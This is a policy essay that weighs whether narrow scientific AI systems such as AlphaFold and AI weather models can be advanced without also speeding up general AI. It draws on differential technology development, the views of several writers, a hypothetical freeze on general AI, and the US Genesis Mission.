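A general model could replace AlphaFold by predicting protein structures itself, or it could run AlphaFold as a tool, much as a chemist runs a DFT program. Kohli's description of systems that help scientists and automate parts of their work fits either case, because those systems still need a source of predictions.

Drug design shows why tools are attractive. As Hassabis explained to Abram, a program proposes a compound and predicts how strongly it will attach to the target protein. It then checks the compound against the body's other 20,000 or so proteins, since attaching to the wrong ones causes side effects. The program changes the compound and repeats the process, and chemists test only the final candidates. Checking 1,000 compounds takes 20 million predictions. At ten seconds each, 100 machines would need just over three weeks. A general model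 could sensibly decide which compound to try next, but having it reason through all 20 million predictions would probably be slow and expensive when a small, specialised network can make them.

The same argument applies to weather, where a trained model produces a forecast with very little computation. It applies less well to work that needs few predictions and a lot of judgement, such as reading the literature or choosing an experiment. AlphaFold and GraphCast never did that work, so general models are adding a new capability there rather than replacing a narrow system.

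Biohub has both kinds of model. Besides ESMFold2, it has released rBio, a conversational language model for reasoning about biology. Hassabis likewise expects the next advances to come from combining general models with the kind of search DeepMind used for Go.

General-purpose systems might also build narrow ones. If Discovery Loop succeeds in automating machine-learning research, its software could run many trials like those that took the AlphaFold team four years. Scientists would still use specialised models, but they might no longer need a team of specialists to build them.

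An organiser could test whether general models are replacing narrow ones by giving the same blind problems to a general model alone, a specialised model alone, and a general model that can call the specialised one. The general model would count as a replacement if it did as well without the specialised model as with it. CASP could run this test on proteins, and ECMWF on each day's weather.

ESMFold2 did well in Biohub's tests against AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. All of these are specialised models, so the results aren't evidence about general ones. The three models it was compared with also date from 2024, and Boltz-1 already has a successor.

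In materials science, the harder test is whether anyone can make what a model proposes. A benchmark from the startup Discovered Materials produced more than 500 candidates that had passed screening by computer. A grader then assessed whether each came with a workable recipe and rated only one, at most 0.2% of the total, plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*. The grader may have been too strict, which only experiments could show, but a general model that proposed crystals faster than GNoME did would face the same problem.

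## Whether narrow scientific AI can be advanced on its own

Hassabis would have liked laboratories to build many systems like AlphaFold before anyone built general AI. The obvious objection is that AlphaFold itself came from a laboratory that was trying to build general AI. As an argument against selective advancement, it goes like this:

1. Breakthroughs in narrow scientific AI need certain talent, computing and engineering.
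2. Only general AI developers have them.
3. Supporting those developers advances general AI.
4. Therefore, nobody can advance narrow scientific AI without also advancing general AI.

People who favour selective advancement could accept this conclusion. They want to speed up the science more than general AI, which doesn't require leaving general AI unaffected. Refuting them requires the further premise that supporting a developer's scientific work brings general AI forward by about as much as the science, which is much harder to believe.

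### How well the premises hold

The first premise fits AlphaFold 2 but hardly fits weather forecasting, where Keisler worked alone with one rented GPU. The premise supports the argument only if the necessary talent, computing and engineering are scarce, and in Keisler's case they weren't.

Companies built these systems first, and people usually cite this to defend the second premise. But it is weak evidence that only a company could have built them, because it doesn't show how long other groups would have taken on their own. Suppose DeepMind needs four years to solve a problem and a group of universities would need six. DeepMind publishes after four years, the universities read the paper and build their own version a year later, and nobody learns that they would have succeeded by themselves. The record would look the same if the universities had needed 20 years.

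Other evidence mostly counts against the second premise. Public laboratories had enough computing power for the final training runs, and ECMWF had the data, the money and the idea. The premise was closest to true for protein science in about 2018, when DeepMind could hire engineers that universities couldn't, though a government could have afforded them. As of 2026, the premise is false as a general claim, because ECMWF, MIT and EPFL have all built systems close to the best in their fields. Isomorphic Labs' private system may be an exception.

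Whether the third premise matters depends on the kind of support. If a government publishes measurements of proteins, developers get data that is useful for biology and nearly useless for chatbots. Developers can spend cash on anything, but modest sums now make little difference. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a government gave it $26 million, roughly the AlphaFold team's salaries for four years, and all of that went into general AI, the money would cover less than six hours of this spending.

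### Differential technological development

The idea of selectively advancing technologies is older than today's AI companies. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called it differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. The order can matter even if every technology arrives eventually, because a vaccine is worth much more before a pandemic than after it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a much earlier example in the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who taught cities to defend themselves so that wars of aggression would become impractical.

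In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) ask when governments and funders could use this approach. Their example is climate change, where developing low-emission energy early can prevent harm. They distinguish defensive, safety and substitute technologies, all of which can reduce a risk. They say the approach requires people to be able to foresee a technology's effects and to change when it arrives relative to other technologies, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

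Narrow scientific AI is mainly a substitute for general AI, since it offers some of the benefits people hope general AI will bring. It doesn't necessarily protect people from dangerous AI systems. A better weather forecast, for example, saves lives but offers no such protection.

Suppose a project brings a scientific result forward by *s* months and general AI by *g* months. The project is selective if *s* is larger than *g*, but someone who fears general AI may still think it a bad idea. If having the science a month earlier is worth *B*, and having general AI a month earlier does harm *C*, the project is worthwhile when

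*B* × *s* > *C* × *g*

For example, a project might bring a result forward by 24 months, or about 720 days, and general AI by one day. Then *s* is about 720 times *g*, and the project is worthwhile unless *C* is more than about 720 times *B*. Someone who believes that general AI could kill everyone might well think *C* is that large.

People also disagree about whether *C* is positive. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, built a simple model using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In that model, it was very unclear whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. It might lower the risk if, for instance, advanced AI helped prevent other disasters.

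### Tool AI and defensive technology

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can have most of AI's benefits without general AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. AlphaGo was extremely capable but could only play Go, so it was a tool that people could control. He would let companies build many such tools, but would limit the computing used for the largest systems and keep what he calls the "Gates" to general AI closed.

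Aguirre's best argument is that the world already has biologists, chemists and nuclear physicists, who need better tools more than they need artificial colleagues. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he accepts that waiting to build general AI would delay some cures, and considers this a real drawback. But people can still build it later, once they know how to control it, and they may not get a second chance if they rush.

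He also points out that AlphaFold needed far less computing than GPT-4, by his estimate a hundred-thousandth as much. The fraction is probably closer to a ten-thousandth, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate and one AlphaFold 2 network took about 2 × 10²¹. A limit on computing low enough to stop another GPT-4 could still leave plenty of room for another AlphaFold.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a similar case in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), which notes that tool AI had just won a Nobel Prize. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any tool that met safety standards, but general AI would have to wait until its makers could give numerical safety guarantees, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thinks this would be worth the wait even if it took a couple of decades.

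However, Tegmark defines a tool as something people can control and use for specific goals, which might include a general chatbot. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on capability, generality or autonomy tends to increase the other two. He also says that driving looks like a narrow task but requires broad knowledge of the world to do safely. The same may be true of predicting whether a drug will work in patients. The case for advancing narrow AI on its own is therefore strongest for problems like protein structure, where a small network can learn nearly everything it needs from one kind of data.

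Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't concentrate power. His examples in *d/acc* (2025) include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and cheap devices that detect airborne viruses. He would also build AI tools for people to use, at least for now, instead of highly autonomous agents. Protective research can have wider benefits too. For example, work on how viruses persist in the body after COVID might help explain Alzheimer's disease.

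The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They say that if general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to rely on good technologies alone, and governments must also slow down the dangerous ones. He would start by making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

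Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless several international bodies sign a new authorisation every week. As Buterin describes it, nobody could authorise one machine without authorising them all, so a pause would stop a weather service's industrial chips along with those of a company training a chatbot.

### Amodei's virtual biologist

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects far more from general AI than from narrow tools. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he calls AlphaFold's success a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". He imagines a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, direct robots or people to run them, and invent new measurement methods.

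Amodei's reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. He believes these discoveries depend mostly on talent and creativity. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

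The case for tool AI faces a serious challenge because many important problems lack the data and clear tests that AlphaFold and the weather models had. A narrow model can't collect the missing data, but a virtual biologist could plan experiments to produce it.

Suppose the world used only narrow tools during the 20 years that Tegmark is prepared to wait. Biologists would have to work 2.5 times as fast as they do now to make 50 years of ordinary progress in that time, and five times as fast to make 100 years of progress. Even the ambitious Genesis Mission aims only to double the productivity of American science within a decade. If Amodei is right, a great many people could therefore die because of the wait.

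But his estimate is, as he says, a guess, and several of the obstacles he lists would also slow a virtual biologist. Cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments take months, and clinical trials take years. The essay also focuses on what happens if things go well. A tenfold speed-up doesn't help if people lose control of the system that produces it, which is why Aguirre and Tegmark would rather wait.

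Amodei also thinks that many of AI's benefits will arrive anyway because market forces are strong, and that people can do more good by working on the risks. That is a reason not to pursue selective advancement, even if it is possible. The argument is less convincing for narrow science, where the market has been unreliable. Drug companies had little reason to build AlphaFold, Google earned little from it, and Meta laid off its protein team. Amodei runs a company that sells general AI, so he is not a neutral judge of how much narrow tools can do.

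### Speeding up an application by months or years

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, takes a position between these two. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that general progress and market forces largely determine when applications appear, so nobody is likely to bring an important one forward by decades. But people could still bring some forward by months or even years if they collected specialised data, wrote tests for developers to aim at, persuaded companies to provide computing power, or made a tool easier to use.

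Even a short lead could be valuable if a protective technology arrives before the danger. Speeding up a technology is also easier than slowing one down, because one group can build a dataset without anyone's permission, while a delay usually needs wide agreement.

The history of the six systems supports this view. The Protein Data Bank and ERA5 supplied data, while CASP and WeatherBench gave newcomers a target. If AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast was reasonable, AlphaFold 2 arrived almost a decade early, which suggests that a focused effort can sometimes achieve more than Forethought expects.

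But Forethought mainly wants to reduce catastrophic risks, and its priorities include tools for forecasting, negotiation and AI safety research. Many of these tools would run on general models. Its plan is therefore mostly about which uses of general AI come first, and it would not always keep narrow AI separate from general AI.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, say such efforts could fail because a company might have built the same thing soon afterwards, or because better AI might make the work trivial to repeat. They suggest choosing applications that the market neglects and work that will be slow to automate, such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. Measuring how drugs bind to proteins fits this description well, and better language models won't make existing measurements obsolete.

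The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed rules that would leave most scientific AI unrestricted. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (January 2026), he suggests that an international project should have a monopoly on training runs that are both very large and meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. The six systems are far too small to qualify, and none was built for such a purpose.

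General models would be the difficult cases. MacAskill acknowledges that someone might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. AI research also has no clear boundary, since a model that can write and test weather-forecasting software has many of the skills needed to improve other neural networks.

### Freezing general AI in 2017, 2020 or 2022

To estimate roughly how much the six systems depended on general AI, suppose that everyone stopped developing new general-purpose networks, training methods and AI chips at the end of a certain year. Scientists could still adapt the existing ones to their own fields. The table gives a judgement of whether each system would have appeared anyway, perhaps a few years late.

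| System | Main borrowed methods | Freeze at end of 2017 | Freeze at end of 2020 | Freeze at end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Transformer (2017), BERT's training exercise (2018) | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| GNoME | Graph networks (2017 or earlier) | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| GraphCast | Graph networks (2017 or earlier), physics simulator (2020) | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| FourCastNet | Vision transformer and Fourier operator (both 2020) | Unlikely | Probably | Yes |
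| Pangu-Weather | Swin transformer (2021) | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes |
| Aurora | Language-model pretraining (2018), Swin transformer and Perceiver (both 2021) | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes |

The 2022 column is the easiest to fill in. None of the six systems needed the general methods that came out of the race after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Aurora came out in 2024, but its main methods were available by 2021.

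A freeze in 2020 would have come too late to stop AlphaFold 2, which had just won its contest. GraphCast's designers already had the simulator they built on. Huawei and Microsoft would have lacked the Swin transformer, but they might have found another way to save computation by limiting comparisons to nearby parts of the map. FourCastNet's team included some of the developers of Fourier operators, so they could probably have combined those operators with the vision transformer themselves.

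The answers for 2017 are much less certain. The transformer was six months old, and AlphaFold 2's team would have had to do without the training task borrowed from BERT. The system would probably still have worked, because no single part accounted for much of its accuracy. The chips of 2017 were also fast enough, since Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on them.

Whether GraphCast could have been developed under the freeze depends on whether the 2020 physics simulator counts as general AI. The simulator had nothing to do with language or reasoning. If the freeze had allowed such research, GraphCast would probably have appeared. Forecasters might then have had an AI model that beat ECMWF's even without the other three weather models.

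The table leaves out money and people, which could change the answers in either direction. Google might have stopped paying for DeepMind in 2017 if it could no longer hope for general AI. Or DeepMind might have put hundreds of researchers to work on proteins, weather and materials, because they would have had few other projects.

A freeze would also set science back more as time went on. Scientists would have lost little by 2024 from a freeze at the end of 2022, but by 2026 they would lack research assistants like those Google is building on Gemini. A slightly later freeze would have avoided some of that loss. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying that GPT-4 and similar models, with further refinement but no larger models, could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

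### Whether scientific projects feed general AI

Scientific projects could speed up general AI by training researchers, attracting new ones or raising money. AlphaFold provides some evidence for the first two. Jumper, who came to AI through protein research, later moved to AI coding tools. Famous results also help a company recruit people who will work on other projects.

A narrow scientific AI project keeps people away from general AI while it lasts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that diverting talented people in this way delays general AI, while the extra excitement and investment bring it sooner. They expect both effects to be small for applications far from the core of AI research.

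The AlphaFold team grew from about ten people in 2018 to 20 in 2020. If it averaged 15 people over four years, it used 60 person-years, much of which machine-learning specialists might otherwise have spent on general AI. AlphaFold could have offset all 60 by leading 12 people who would never otherwise have worked on general AI to spend five years each on it, and a leader like Jumper may contribute as much as several ordinary researchers. But nobody seems to have measured whether AlphaFold increased or reduced the total work on general AI, and the answer isn't obvious.

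Keeping scientific AI out of companies would not stop people from moving to general AI developers. Amodei worked on proteins and built probes for studying neurons before he led an AI company. University science trains many people in mathematics and programming, and general AI developers can hire them whether or not they have worked on narrow AI.

AlphaFold earned too little to fund much general AI work. NVIDIA is a better example of a company that makes money from scientific AI, because scientific groups buy or rent its chips. But the training runs for the six systems were tiny compared with those for chatbots.

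Methods have mostly moved from general AI to science. AlphaFold 2's special treatment of triangles of amino acids and GraphCast's long links across the globe have no obvious use in a chatbot. Projects that automate research itself are more worrying. If Discovery Loop manages to automate machine learning, for example, it could speed up general AI directly.

### Datasets, prizes and new institutions

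Paying for data has the best record of advancing narrow scientific AI, as the Protein Data Bank and ERA5 show. But such collections can take decades to build and cost far more than the models trained on them.

A funder can now pay for data that a field is known to lack. In 2025 the British government promised up to £8 million to OpenBind, a group that plans to collect 20 times as much data on how drugs bind to proteins as researchers had gathered in the previous 50 years. General AI developers will be able to use such data too, but it will mainly help them with biology.

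Prizes can work when the data exist and anyone can recognise success. The Vesuvius Challenge offered $700,000 for reading several passages of a Roman scroll that the eruption of AD 79 had turned to charcoal. Three students won it in early 2024 by training neural networks to find traces of ink in X-ray scans. The same sum would have paid the AlphaFold team for less than six weeks. But a prize pays only the winner, after the work is done, so it would not have supported DeepMind's researchers through four years in which most of their ideas failed.

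Focused research organisations could solve that problem. They are non-profits that employ a full-time team for several years to build one tool or dataset, much as a startup would. Convergent Research, an American non-profit, has launched several since 2021. None of the six systems came from one, so there is no proof yet that they can produce another AlphaFold.

Developing narrow scientific AI at a separate institution doesn't guarantee that its progress stays separate from that of general-purpose laboratories. One such institution develops Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and Google DeepMind used Lean to train its AlphaProof system to reason about mathematics.

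Larger non-profit institutes, such as the Arc Institute and Biohub, have produced impressive models, though with help or staff from technology companies. Biohub, with its own researchers and chips, is the closest equivalent to an AlphaFold team outside a company.

### The first year of the Genesis Mission

The United States is trying something much broader with the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it with its 17 national laboratories. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the American think tank IFP, lists 26 challenges, including fusion, water supplies, nuclear weapons and digitising old nuclear records. The order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

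Many of the challenges will need specially built models, according to IFP, so the programme could advance a good deal of narrow scientific AI. But it also involves general AI developers. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, have signed agreements with the department. Members of its consortium are supposed to contribute computing, AI services or expertise in return for access to government data, facilities and specialists.

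This exchange could help public scientists catch up or mostly help the companies. IFP recommends using the exchange to give federally funded scientists access to private resources, rather than just giving public money and data to industry. It also advises the department to concentrate on datasets, where the department has a long record of success. Brookhaven National Laboratory, one of the 17, started the collection that became the Protein Data Bank.

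By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). IFP mentions $320 million in awards for a shared platform and $294 million for teams working on the challenges. If these sums covered all the projects, the average would be about $2.1 million, or a twelfth of the AlphaFold team's estimated salaries. Some projects will get much more than the average, but the money still looks thinly spread for a programme intended to produce major breakthroughs.

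The department demonstrated the platform in July 2026 after several delays, as FedScoop (2026) reported, and about 278 teams were to get access. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found that an early round of awards seemed to mix new projects with AI programmes the department had already planned, some of which had been open to applicants since 2024.

One year is too short to judge the programme's science, since AlphaFold 2 took about four. But the programme's aims already differ from those of people who want to hold general AI back. The Department of Energy now describes the programme's purpose as using "Super Intelligence" for science and speaks of a global race. It also plans to help prepare 100,000 scientists and technical workers over ten years. Aguirre had called for a national investment in scientific AI, but as an alternative to such a race.

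Some scientists may also lose funding to the programme. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads the programme, denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If the reports are right, the slow experimental work that future narrow systems will need for training data could lose funding.
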